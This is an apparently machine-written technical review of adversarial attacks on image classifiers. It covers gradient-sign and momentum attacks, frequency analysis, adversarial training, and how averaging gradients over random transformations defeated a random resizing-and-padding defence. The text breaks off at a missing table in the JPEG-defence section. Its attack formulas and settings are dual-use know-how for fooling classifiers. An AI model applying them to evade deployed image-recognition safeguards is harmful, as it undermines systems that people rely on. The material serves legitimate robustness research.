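# Spectrum simulation attacks and randomised input defences for image classifiers

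## Background: adversarial images, transfer attacks and image frequencies

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture, usually invisible to people, computed to make the classifier choose a wrong label. Such perturbations depend on fine details of the pixels, so one family of defences randomly disturbs every incoming picture, for instance by resizing it or adding noise, before the classifier processes it. *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the spectrum simulation attack, which often gets past these defences even though the attacker has no access to the defended classifier. The attack computes the perturbation using many copies of the picture, each with a randomly altered mix of coarse and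 fine detail.

### Budgets, success measures and the shared test set

A computer stores a colour picture as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one grid each for red, green and blue. The attacker starts from a picture x with true label y and produces an adversarial image x′. A budget ε (epsilon) usually limits the change to each pixel value: ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. Most experiments on transfer attacks set ε to 16, about 6% of the full range. Because the limit applies to each value separately, the attacker may change all 268,203 values in a 299 × 299 colour picture by up to 16 each.

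Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this limit is unrealistic, since real attackers need not keep their changes small. They defend it as a well-defined test, arguing that a model that fails within the limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, which they hold, and uses it to try to fool a victim model. Attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that the victim misclassifies, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly, so the two add up to 100% on the same images. Attack papers tend to report attack success rate, while defence papers tend to report robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended models, lists robust accuracy next to clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images).

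Attack success rates depend partly on the victim's clean accuracy, because the usual formula counts every wrong label on an adversarial image, including labels the victim would have got wrong without the attack. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by testing only on images that all its models classified correctly. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, reports three attacks of quite different strength that all score between 39.7% and 40.6% against one defended model. Most of that 40% probably consists of images that the model misclassifies even without an attack.

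Many of these experiments use the same 1,000 test pictures, which come from a competition that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how the organisers collected pictures that were not in any public dataset, labelled them with a classifier trained on ImageNet (a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories), and checked the labels by hand. Researchers call the set "ImageNet-compatible" because an ImageNet classifier can label the pictures without retraining. Competitors received these 1,000 pictures for development, while the organisers kept another 5,000 secret for the final ranking.

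The set is small enough for sampling error to matter. For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so a difference of one or two points between two attacks is weak evidence that one is better.

### Three kinds of attacker

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, may change and knows. Most of the attacks discussed here are untargeted, which means they succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label. The perturbation budget defines what the attacker may change. The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker knows.

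A white-box attacker has the victim model and all its parameters, and can compute gradients on it. A query-based attacker can only send images to the victim and see its output, which may be scores for every label or just the top label. A transfer attacker has neither the victim's gradients nor query access, so this attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and hopes that it also works on the victim. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) defines this condition strictly, ruling out any adaptation to the target system.

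A white-box attacker can do everything the other two can: query the model, or ignore its parameters and use a surrogate. Robustness to white-box attackers therefore implies robustness to the others, as Carlini and colleagues point out, and the reverse does not hold. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the point mathematically. The quantity of interest is the adversarial risk

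L = average over pictures of [ max loss(x′, y) over all x′ within the budget ].

Nobody can search every x′ within the budget, so experiments use the one that a particular attack finds. Its loss cannot exceed the maximum loss within the budget. If a transfer attack succeeds on 40% of images, then at least 40% have a damaging perturbation within the budget, and the true share could be as high as 100%.

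A defence's measured accuracy can fall sharply under a stronger attack. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that passes each image through a denoising network trained to undo perturbations. At a perturbation budget of 2, it kept 75% accuracy under the original style of evaluation and 0% under their stronger attack. The same denoising method won the defence track of the 2017 competition, where it correctly classified 95.3% of adversarial images on average across all submitted attacks, but only 11.8% of those from the most damaging attack.

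A successful transfer attack is therefore stronger evidence about a defence than a failed one. Success shows that the least informed kind of attacker can beat the defence, whereas failure may only mean that the defended model has different weaknesses from the surrogate.

Randomised defences also rely on keeping their random numbers secret from the attacker. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works (Kerckhoffs' principle, from cryptography). Carlini and colleagues accept fresh random numbers for each input as a legitimate secret, comparable to an encryption key, provided the attacker knows their distribution. They insist on testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the specific defence, and regard tests against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum.

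### Gradient sign attacks and the overfitting problem

Attacks on neural networks use the same tools as training, a loss function and its gradient. The loss J(x, y) grows as the network gives less probability to the true label y of image x. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it. The attacker uses the gradient ∇J(x, y), which gives how fast the loss rises with each pixel value.

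The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up if a higher value raises the loss and down if a lower value does. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a crude step works. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays at ε. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

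The linear approximation gets worse over a long step. The iterative version (I-FGSM), which *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced as the "basic iterative method", takes T small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)))

Clip keeps each value within ε of its original. Typical settings are ε = 16, T = 10 and α = ε/T = 1.6.

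Iterating makes the attack much stronger against the surrogate but weaker against other networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) took adversarial images that fooled Google's Inception-v3 classifier and counted how many also fooled the related Inception-v4. The share was 47% for the single-step method and 33% for the iterative method. A variant that steps towards the label the network considers least likely fooled its surrogate more than 99% of the time, but only 9% of the images that did so also fooled the second network. Kurakin et al. suggested that iterative methods overfit to the parameters of one network.

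Overfitting normally describes a model that has memorised quirks of its training data. Dong and colleagues apply the idea to adversarial images, treating the image as the model being trained and the surrogate as its training data. Two networks trained on the same task have similar decision boundaries around a picture, but each has small irregular regions where its own loss is high and the other's is not. An attack that takes the locally steepest direction at every step easily ends up in one of these regions. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, success against other models fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten.

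Their remedy (MI-FGSM) adds momentum, a running total of past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total starts at g₀ = 0. Dividing each gradient by its ‖·‖₁, the sum of its absolute values, puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total is kept at each step. The best value was about 1, and at μ = 1, g is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far. Directions that recur across steps therefore build up and outweigh those that appear only once.

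The table gives attack success rates in per cent at a budget of 16. The 2017 columns come from Dong and colleagues, and the 2026 columns from Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, a classifier from another standard family, as the surrogate. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

| Attack | Inception-v3, surrogate (2017) | Inception-v4 (2017) | ResNet-50, surrogate (2026) | Inception-v3 (2026) | ViT (2026) |
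| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 49.2 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 99.6 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 99.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

The three attacks rank in the same order in results nine years apart, though momentum alone transfers poorly to the transformer. Momentum now serves mainly as a baseline and a component of other attacks. GRA, a later gradient-based method in the same benchmark, averages 67.9% over the surrogate and twelve other models, compared with 38.3% for momentum.

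Momentum helps, but the reason is less settled. Dong and colleagues found that successive steps agree more in direction with momentum, which fits the idea that the attack avoids the irregular regions. But steadier steps also produce a larger perturbation, which could also explain the benefit. A pixel that moves up in seven of ten steps and down in three ends 6.4 above its starting value, while one that moves up every time ends the full 16 above it. Dong and colleagues mention this second explanation, but their experiments do not separate the two.

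They also attacked several surrogates together by averaging the networks' output scores. Momentum images computed on a single network fooled Inception-v3 between 53.6% and 69.8% of the time, depending on which of three networks was used, while images computed on all three together fooled it 87.9% of the time. A perturbation that works on several models is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Collecting and training good surrogates takes substantial resources, so several later attacks, including spectrum simulation, transform the image to make a single surrogate stand in for many.

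### Image frequencies and the discrete cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a picture as a sum of fixed patterns, each a wave of light and dark across the grid. The amount of each pattern is its coefficient, and the set of all coefficients is the picture's spectrum. For an n by n grid x holding one colour channel, the transform is

D(x) = A x Aᵀ

where A is an n by n matrix and Aᵀ is its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. The rows of A sample cosine waves. The first row is constant, the next goes through half a cycle from one side of the picture to the other, the next through a full cycle, and so on. Multiplying by A on the left measures how the picture varies from top to bottom, and multiplying by Aᵀ on the right measures how it varies from left to right. The matrix is orthogonal, meaning that A Aᵀ is the identity matrix, so the transform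 loses nothing and x = Aᵀ D(x) A recovers the picture exactly.

A patch of two by two pixels is enough to see it work. Let the top row be 100 and 120 and the bottom row 80 and 100. For n = 2 the rows of A are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the product A x Aᵀ comes down to four sums:

| Pattern | Calculation | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform brightness | (100 + 120 + 80 + 100) / 2 | 200 |
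| Left minus right | (100 − 120 + 80 − 100) / 2 | −20 |
| Top minus bottom | (100 + 120 − 80 − 100) / 2 | 20 |
| Checkerboard | (100 − 120 − 80 + 100) / 2 | 0 |

The spectrum is a matrix with 200 and −20 in its top row and 20 and 0 in its bottom row. The 200 is twice the average brightness. The −20 means that the patch is brighter towards the right, and the 20 means that it is brighter at the top. The 0 means that the patch has no checkerboard component. Inverting the transform gives (200 − 20 + 20 + 0)/2 = 100 for the top-left pixel, which matches its original value.

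Changing one coefficient changes every pixel. If an attacker raises the checkerboard coefficient from 0 to 4, the top row of the patch becomes 102 and 118, and the bottom row becomes 78 and 102. Each pixel shifts by 2, in alternating directions, which makes this a small high-frequency perturbation, well within a budget of 16.

In a photograph's spectrum, the low frequencies are in the upper left corner and have the largest coefficients. They carry the broad layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground or the rough outline of a dog. The high frequencies fill the rest and carry the texture of fur and grass, the sharpness of edges and the noise from the camera sensor. Without them a photograph looks blurred, though a person can usually still tell what it shows.

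Adversarial perturbations tend to look like high-frequency noise, so blurring and compression are natural defences to try. However, Kurakin and colleagues warn in their competition report that blurring often reveals a substantial low-frequency part as well. Classifiers also differ in the frequencies they are sensitive to, and Long and colleagues built their attack on that observation. They apply the DCT to the whole image, one colour channel at a time, and rescale the coefficients at random.

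### Adversarial training

Several of the defended models in later experiments rest on adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial images with their correct labels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats it as two nested problems:

choose parameters θ to minimise the average of [ max J(x′, y; θ) over all x′ within the budget ].

Adversarial training alternates between an attack, which approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training, which handles the outer minimum. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Kurakin and colleagues scaled the method up to ImageNet in 2016, replacing 16 of every 32 training images with single-step adversarial images computed on the current network. Accuracy on single-step images at a budget of 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%,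 but accuracy against the iterative least-likely-label attack was 1.5%.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that the training had made the loss curve sharply near each image, so a single gradient pointed in a poor direction. The model had mostly learned to weaken the attack, an effect known as gradient masking. Perturbations computed on other models do not depend on that gradient, so they fooled the model more often. The single-step attack computed on the trained Inception-v3 itself produced an error rate of 26.6%, while the strongest attack transferred from another model produced 40.8%. A badly chosen white-box attack can therefore underestimate the errors that even a transfer attack can cause.

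Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its adversarial images from other, fixed models, so the model being trained cannot weaken their perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues report that for Inception-ResNet-v2, a larger relative of Inception-v3, the worst error over the transferred attacks fell from 44.4% to 27.0%, while error on clean images rose only from 19.6% to 20.2%. The gain does not extend to white-box iterative attacks. Their three models appear as targets throughout the literature on transfer attacks, under the names Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens. In 2017 Dong and colleagues used momentum and six surrogates at once to make a stronger transfer attack than those Tramèr and colleagues had tested, and it fooled the three models 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of the time, respectively.

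Long and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adversarial training made models less sensitive to high-frequency perturbations but left them vulnerable to low-frequency ones.

Tramèr and colleagues released their Inception-ResNet-v2 model while the 2017 competition was still running, and most of the final submissions built on it. The second-placed entry in the defence track randomly resized and padded images before passing them to the model.

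## Random resizing and padding, and how averaged gradients defeated it

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) describe their second-placed entry in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. They expected small changes to the picture, such as resizing it, to defeat an overfitted perturbation much as switching to another network does. A white-box attacker can allow for a fixed change by computing gradients through it, so the defence draws a new change at random for every picture. The attacker must then choose a perturbation without knowing which change will follow.

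### How the defence works

The defence adds two operations in front of an existing classifier. For a network that normally takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, the steps are:

1. Draw a whole number r at random from 299 to 330 and resize the picture to r × r.
2. Place the result at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fill the rest of the frame with zeros.
3. Classify the framed picture with the unmodified network.

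A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so it can take a slightly larger picture without retraining. Xie and colleagues kept the range of sizes narrow, since accuracy on clean pictures drops when the size changes a lot.

A picture of size r leaves 331 − r columns to fill with zeros. Anything from none to all of them can go on the left, which gives 332 − r horizontal positions, and there are equally many vertical ones. Adding up over the sizes gives the number of different patterns:

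Σ (332 − r)² for r = 299 to 330 = 33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528

The patterns are not equally likely. Size 299 has 1,089 possible positions and size 330 has only four. If the defence draws all sizes equally often, each pattern of size 330 comes up once in 128 pictures, and each pattern of size 299 once in 34,848.

### Three tests with increasingly informed attackers

Xie and colleagues tested the defence on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly without it. On unaltered pictures, the defence lowered accuracy slightly, from 100% to 97.3% on Inception-v3 and to 99.3% on Inception-ResNet-v2.

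For the attacks they used FGSM at budgets of 2, 5 and 10, and two iterative methods that look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current picture, moves to the nearest decision boundary and repeats. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖ + c · max( Z(y) − largest other score, −κ )

where Z(y) is the network's raw score for the true label. The second term falls until some wrong label leads the true one by a margin κ, and c sets its weight against the size of the change.

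In the "vanilla" setting, the attacker does not know about the defence and attacks the bare network. In the single-pattern setting, the attacker knows the defence but computes every gradient with one fixed pattern, the picture at its original size in the centre of the frame with 16 zeros on each side. The ensemble-pattern setting uses 21 fixed patterns at once. Twenty of them place the picture at size 299, 307, 315 or 323 in one of the corners or the centre, and the other resizes it to 331 to fill the frame. This test required a lot of computation, so Xie and colleagues ran it on only 500 pictures.

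The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "no defence" column gives the accuracy of the network alone against the vanilla attack. The lower three rows use the Inception-ResNet-v2 that underwent ensemble adversarial training.

| Network and attack | No defence | Vanilla | Single pattern | 21 patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3, FGSM at 10 | 33.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
| Inception-v3, DeepFool | 0.0 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
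| Inception-v3, Carlini-Wagner | 0.0 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |
| Adversarially trained, FGSM at 10 | 90.2 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 87.9 |
| Adversarially trained, DeepFool | 0.2 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 93.5 |
| Adversarially trained, Carlini-Wagner | 0.9 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 86.1 |

Random resizing and padding restored almost all of the accuracy lost to the two iterative attacks. An attacker who knew about the defence but used a single resizing and padding pattern did no better than one who didn't know about it. FGSM perturbations remained effective more often, as single-step perturbations also do when transferred between networks. Adversarial training protected against these perturbations, so Xie and colleagues recommended combining it with random resizing and padding.

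The choice of iterative attacks makes the defence look stronger than it is, though. An attack that seeks the smallest perturbation stops just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can push the image back. Kurakin and colleagues note this weakness in an older attack of the same type, where rounding the pixel values to 8 bits can be enough to defeat it. An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget has no reason to stop at the boundary, so the 96.9% partly reflects how fragile minimal perturbations are.

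Xie and colleagues also tried random changes of brightness, saturation, hue and contrast, which alter pixel values without moving anything. These were much less effective. With random brightness alone, Inception-v3 had 79.4% accuracy against DeepFool. Against FGSM at a budget of 10, it had 33.2%, compared with 33.0% for the undefended network. Training had already included all four kinds of change, which may be part of the reason.

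### The 2017 competition

For the competition, Xie and colleagues put random resizing and padding in front of the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. They narrowed the sizes to 310–330, which leaves 3,794 patterns, mirrored the image half of the time, and averaged the network's predictions over 30 random patterns. The entry had an average accuracy of 0.924 over all the submitted attacks, which had budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16, and came second of 107 defences. The same network without randomisation scored 0.773 and came 56th.

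The competition tested the defence against transfer attacks by people who did not know about the randomisation. Even so, its accuracy against the most damaging attack was 25.2%, according to the organisers' results, though this was far above the 1.9% worst case of the adversarially trained network alone. Rafael Moraes's entry, which ranked 24th on average accuracy, had the highest worst-case accuracy, at 53.6%.

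Sangxia Huang's entry, second in the track for untargeted attacks, was already suited to attacking randomised defences. It averaged gradients over random projective transformations, which can shift, stretch, rotate and tilt a picture. It fooled every defence in its scoring on at least 34.1% of pictures, while the winning attack's lowest rate was 13.6%. The two attacks also differed in their surrogates and step sizes, so the averaging may not account for the whole difference.

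### Why a single pixel can matter

To separate the effects of resizing and padding, Xie and colleagues nearly eliminated the randomness. They first enlarged their 500 pictures to 330 × 330, so that a 331 × 331 frame left only four possible positions. In the padding test, they computed each perturbation on three of these positions together and then classified the picture in the fourth. In the resizing test, they computed it at size 330 and classified the picture at size 331. The table shows the accuracy of Inception-v3 in per cent.

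| Attack | Padding: attacked positions | Padding: fourth position | Resizing: attacked size | Resizing: one pixel larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM at 10 | 34.5 | 38.8 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepFool | 0.9 | 97.2 | 2.6 | 99.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.8 | 70.2 | 2.6 | 97.8 |

Enlarging the image by one pixel made nearly every DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner perturbation ineffective. Padding seems less effective, but the attacker had three patterns to work with in the padding test and only one in the resizing test.

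The following calculation only illustrates how such a small change could have such a large effect. Xie and colleagues did not analyse image frequencies, and their experiments did not test it. If the left edges of the two versions are aligned and the columns are numbered from 0, column i of the enlarged picture takes its value from position i × 330/331 of the smaller one, which equals i − i/331. The gap between the column number and the sampling position therefore grows from zero at the left edge to half a pixel in the middle and almost a full pixel at the right edge.

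Shifting a wave pattern by s pixels changes its phase by 360° × s/p, where p is the length of one light-dark cycle in pixels. Columns that alternate between light and dark have a period of 2 pixels, so a one-pixel shift changes their phase by 180° and puts every light column where a dark one was. The same shift changes the phase of a pattern with a period of 32 pixels by only about 11°.

Resizing also blends pixels. A position between two columns has no value, so the usual method, linear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the neighbours. Halfway between a column of +1 and a column of −1, the average is 0. In general, sampling at the halfway points multiplies the amplitude of a wave with a period of p pixels by cos(180°/p).

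| Period in pixels | Phase change from a one-pixel shift | Strength left at halfway points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 180° | 0% |
| 4 | 90° | 71% |
| 8 | 45° | 92% |
| 32 | 11° | 99.5% |

When an image is enlarged by one pixel, its finest pattern keeps its full strength at the left edge, fades to nothing in the middle and returns reversed at the right edge. Its correlation with the original pattern averages about zero across the width, while a pattern with a period of 32 pixels is almost unchanged. Padding shifts the image by whole pixels, so it changes the phase without weakening the pattern.

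This explanation has limits. The picture moves together with its perturbation, so a network whose response did not depend on position at all would respond to both as before. Real networks do depend on position at fine scales. Inception-v3 and similar networks skip every second row and column at several stages of processing, so their response to a fine pattern depends on which columns it falls on. The full defence can also move a picture by up to 32 pixels, which is a full cycle of even the pattern with a period of 32. A perturbation can remain effective under such shifts only if the network responds to it at any position, much as it responds to the outline of a dog.

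More recently, *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, measured how transformations affect perturbations that weren't designed to withstand them. At a budget of 16, shrinking the images to 64 × 64 pixels cut attack success to between 3.2% and 60.9%, depending on the detector, and random 64 × 64 crops cut it to between 7.7% and 43.7%. Both changes also discard most of the image. A random horizontal flip changed the success rate by at most 7.9 points, so some random changes hardly affect a perturbation.

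### Expectation over transformation

Xie and colleagues wrote that it would be "computationally impossible" for an attacker to take all 12,528 patterns into account. They argued that fooling the classifier under so many patterns at once would take extremely long and that the attack might never converge. A method from the same year spares the attacker from going through them all.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed expectation over transformation (EOT) for physical objects, whose appearance changes with camera angle and lighting. A classifier labelled their best-known example, a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface pattern, as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They also made 1,000 flat adversarial images and put each through 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness change and noise. On average,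 the classifier gave 96.4% of the transformed versions the attacker's chosen label. Wider ranges of transformation generally required larger perturbations.

An ordinary attack maximises the loss on one version of the picture. EOT maximises the average loss over a distribution T of random transformations t:

maximise E[ J(t(x′), y) ] over all x′ within the budget, with t drawn from T

In the original version, the attacker raises the probability of a chosen label and limits the average visible difference between t(x′) and t(x). The form above is the untargeted equivalent with the usual perturbation budget.

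To follow the gradient of this average, the attacker needs

∇E[ J(t(x′), y) ] = E[ ∇J(t(x′), y) ]

For resizing and padding, the equation follows from elementary calculus. The average is a sum over 12,528 patterns, each weighted by a probability that does not depend on the picture, so the derivative of the sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives. The equation also holds for continuous choices, such as a random angle, under mild conditions, for instance if the gradients stay bounded.

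Each term is easy to compute. Resizing and padding are both linear, so a pattern t acts on the picture as multiplication by a matrix M, and the chain rule gives

∇J(t(x′), y) = Mᵀ g

where g is the gradient at the 331 × 331 input of the network. In practice, multiplying by Mᵀ means cutting away the part of g that lies over the border and distributing the rest back over the original pixels, in the same proportions in which the resizing blended them.

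To estimate the average, the attacker draws m fresh patterns at every step, computes the gradient through each one, and moves the picture in the direction of the mean gradient. The estimate is correct on average for any m, and its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so 30 draws leave about 18% of the error of a single draw. The error also depends on how much the gradients differ between patterns, but not directly on how many patterns are possible, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends mainly on how many people answer and hardly on the size of the country.

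Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, call their similarity "gradient consensus". They define it as the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients gᵢ and gⱼ through two transformations:

Γ = ( gᵢ · gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖) )²

They argue that most randomised defences leave the gradients partly aligned, so an attacker who averages them recovers the shared direction. One flaw in the definition is that squaring removes the sign, so two exactly opposite gradients count as full consensus, even though a step that raises the loss under one transformation would lower it under the other.

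A simple model shows how much averaging can gain. Suppose that all gradients have equal length and that any two have a cosine of c = 0.1. The cosine between the mean of m gradients and the gradient for a new, unseen pattern is then typically about

c / √( (1 + (m − 1)c) / m )

This cosine is 0.1 for m = 1 and 0.28 for m = 30, and it approaches 0.32 with unlimited samples. Thirty samples therefore give most of the possible benefit. Even 0.1 is a strong signal, since two random directions in a space of 268,203 pixel values typically have a cosine of around 0.002. Averaging would not help if the gradients had nothing in common. Guesmi and Shafique try to get closer to that by training a set of small filters to make the gradients less similar.

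### The attack on random resizing and padding

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 whose designers argued that they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. The gradient may be missing or wrong because an operation has no useful derivative, it may vanish or explode in a very long computation, or it may be random, in which case they call it a "stochastic gradient". An attacker who uses a single random draw gets a poor estimate of the true gradient, and the attack stalls even though damaging perturbations exist within the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

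Random resizing and padding was among the six. The attackers knew the network and the distribution of patterns, but not the pattern drawn at test time. They attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, with a maximum change of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to a budget of 8. They had to make the network give each picture a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing just any error. Their code used 1,000 steps with 30 sampled patterns per step, or 30,000 gradient computations per picture.

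The random draw was the defender's only secret, yet the attack reached its target label on 100% of the pictures and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. An attack counted as a success only if the defended network was wrong in all ten runs. A perturbation that works on 90% of resizing and padding patterns would pass this test only 35% of the time.

Athalye and colleagues compare their 0.0% with 32.8%, the lowest accuracy on Inception-v3 that Xie and colleagues had reported. The 32.8% comes from FGSM with 21 patterns at a budget of 10, so the new attack lowered accuracy further with a smaller change to the image. Athalye and colleagues did not report an attack on the competition entry, which also used adversarial training.

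The 21-pattern test had already pointed to this result. The defence never enlarges a picture to 331, so only 20 of the test's patterns are among the defence's 12,528, or 0.16% of them. Yet when the Carlini-Wagner attack used 21 patterns instead of one, the error rate of Inception-v3 rose from 2.6% to 37.1%. If each pattern had required a different perturbation, one that fooled 21 of them would have gained little against the rest. With FGSM at a budget of 10, accuracy was 30.4% on the 21 patterns used in the attack and 32.8% on random ones, so these perturbations worked almost as well on random patterns.

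Accuracy had fallen sharply as the attacker added patterns, and nothing suggested that the fall would stop at 21. Xie and colleagues nevertheless read these numbers as evidence that the defence held up "even under this very strong attack scenario". Athalye and colleagues conclude that the ensemble attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. The Carlini-Wagner attack left only 0.6% accuracy on those 21 patterns, compared with 62.9% on random ones. Drawing new patterns at every step prevents this overfitting, because the attack never keeps one small set long enough for the perturbation to fit it.

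### How much averaging the attack needs

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues reran the attack with one random pattern per step instead of 30. After 200 steps, it succeeded on 100% of pictures. It used 150 times fewer gradient computations than the original attack, and the attacker saw at most 200 of the 12,528 patterns.

This seems to conflict with the single-pattern test, where accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack stayed at 97.4%. Both attacks used one pattern at a time, but Xie and colleagues kept the same one throughout, whereas Gao and colleagues drew a new one at each step. The steps add up in the image, so changes that recur under many patterns accumulate and the others tend to cancel. This averages over patterns across steps, as EOT does within each step. The Carlini-Wagner attack also searches for a minimal perturbation,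 whereas the later attack could use a fixed budget.

Gao and colleagues found the same thing with a defence that rotates the picture by a random angle of up to 90° either way. At a budget of 8, the attack succeeded 100% of the time both with 50 steps of one sample each and with 10 steps of five. Extra samples per step helped only when the randomness was much stronger. Against heavy Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), 100 steps with ten samples per step reached the target label on 40.3% of pictures, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one.

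Randomness can still slow an attack. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, attacked three other randomised defences on 100 ImageNet pictures and defeated all of them. Without randomness, the attack raised the probability of the target label to 0.8 in fewer than 20 iterations. Against random cropping and rescaling, reaching 0.6 took 20 to 50 iterations, depending on the crop size, and against the defence that was slowest to break, it took about 140. Sharad, Truong and colleagues suggest that this delay may be enough protection where an attacker has to work in real time or can make only very small changes. But 140 iterations are hardly an obstacle for an attacker who can prepare a picture in advance. Athalye and colleagues argue that longer computing time does not make a defence more robust, even if an attack takes ten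 seconds instead of one.

Averaging the classifier's predictions does not solve the problem either. *Stochastic Security* (2020) recommends judging a randomised defence by its average prediction over many draws, because a single draw can be right or wrong by luck. It reports that EOT usually uses 10 to 30 samples. Xie and colleagues' competition entry averaged its predictions over 30 patterns. Averaging makes the output steadier on clean images, but it also brings the classifier closer to the average that EOT targets.

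EOT is limited because it optimises for the average random draw, while the classifier uses a particular one. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) measured this mismatch for defences that add noise to a picture and remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images. The EOT gradient had a mean correlation of only 0.17 with the gradient for the draw that the defence used at test time. This suggests that EOT against these defences resembles a transfer attack from one set of random draws to another. Resizing and padding patterns have enough in common for this kind of transfer to succeed every time.

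Averaging also works without gradients. A query-based attacker can send the same picture several times and average the outputs before choosing the next change. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with up to ten queries per step. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against a defence that randomises the input, and about 70% against two that add randomness elsewhere in the classifier.

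Other designers responded to the failure of random resizing by making the input less predictable. One later defence draws on 25 kinds of transformation, each with its own random settings.

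## Random filtering, compression and the barrage of random transforms

Random resizing moves an image's pixels but keeps most of its fine detail. Filters and compression remove fine detail, which is where adversarial perturbations tend to be. *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) uses JPEG compression as a defence and randomly varies its strength from one part of the image to the next.

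### Random JPEG quality

JPEG cuts an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, applies the DCT to each block and rounds every coefficient c to a multiple of a step size q:

c′ = q · round(c / q)

High frequencies generally get larger steps, and a lower quality setting makes the steps larger. With a step of q = 10, a perturbation that raises a coefficient from 0 to 4 disappears, because 4 rounds to 0. Rounding can also enlarge a change. If the original coefficient is 43, adding 4 moves the rounded value from 40 to 50.

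SHIELD randomly chooses one of four compression quality settings (20, 40, 60 or 80) for each block of an image. A 299 × 299 image has 1,444 blocks, counting the incomplete ones at the edges, so there are 4¹⁴⁴⁴ possible patterns, a number with 870 digits. Random resizing and padding has 12,528 possible patterns. Four networks, each retrained on images compressed at one of the four settings, then vote on the label.

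Das and colleagues tested SHIELD on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The attacker had the original network, a ResNet-50, but did not know about the defence. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a budget of 4 for the last two attacks.

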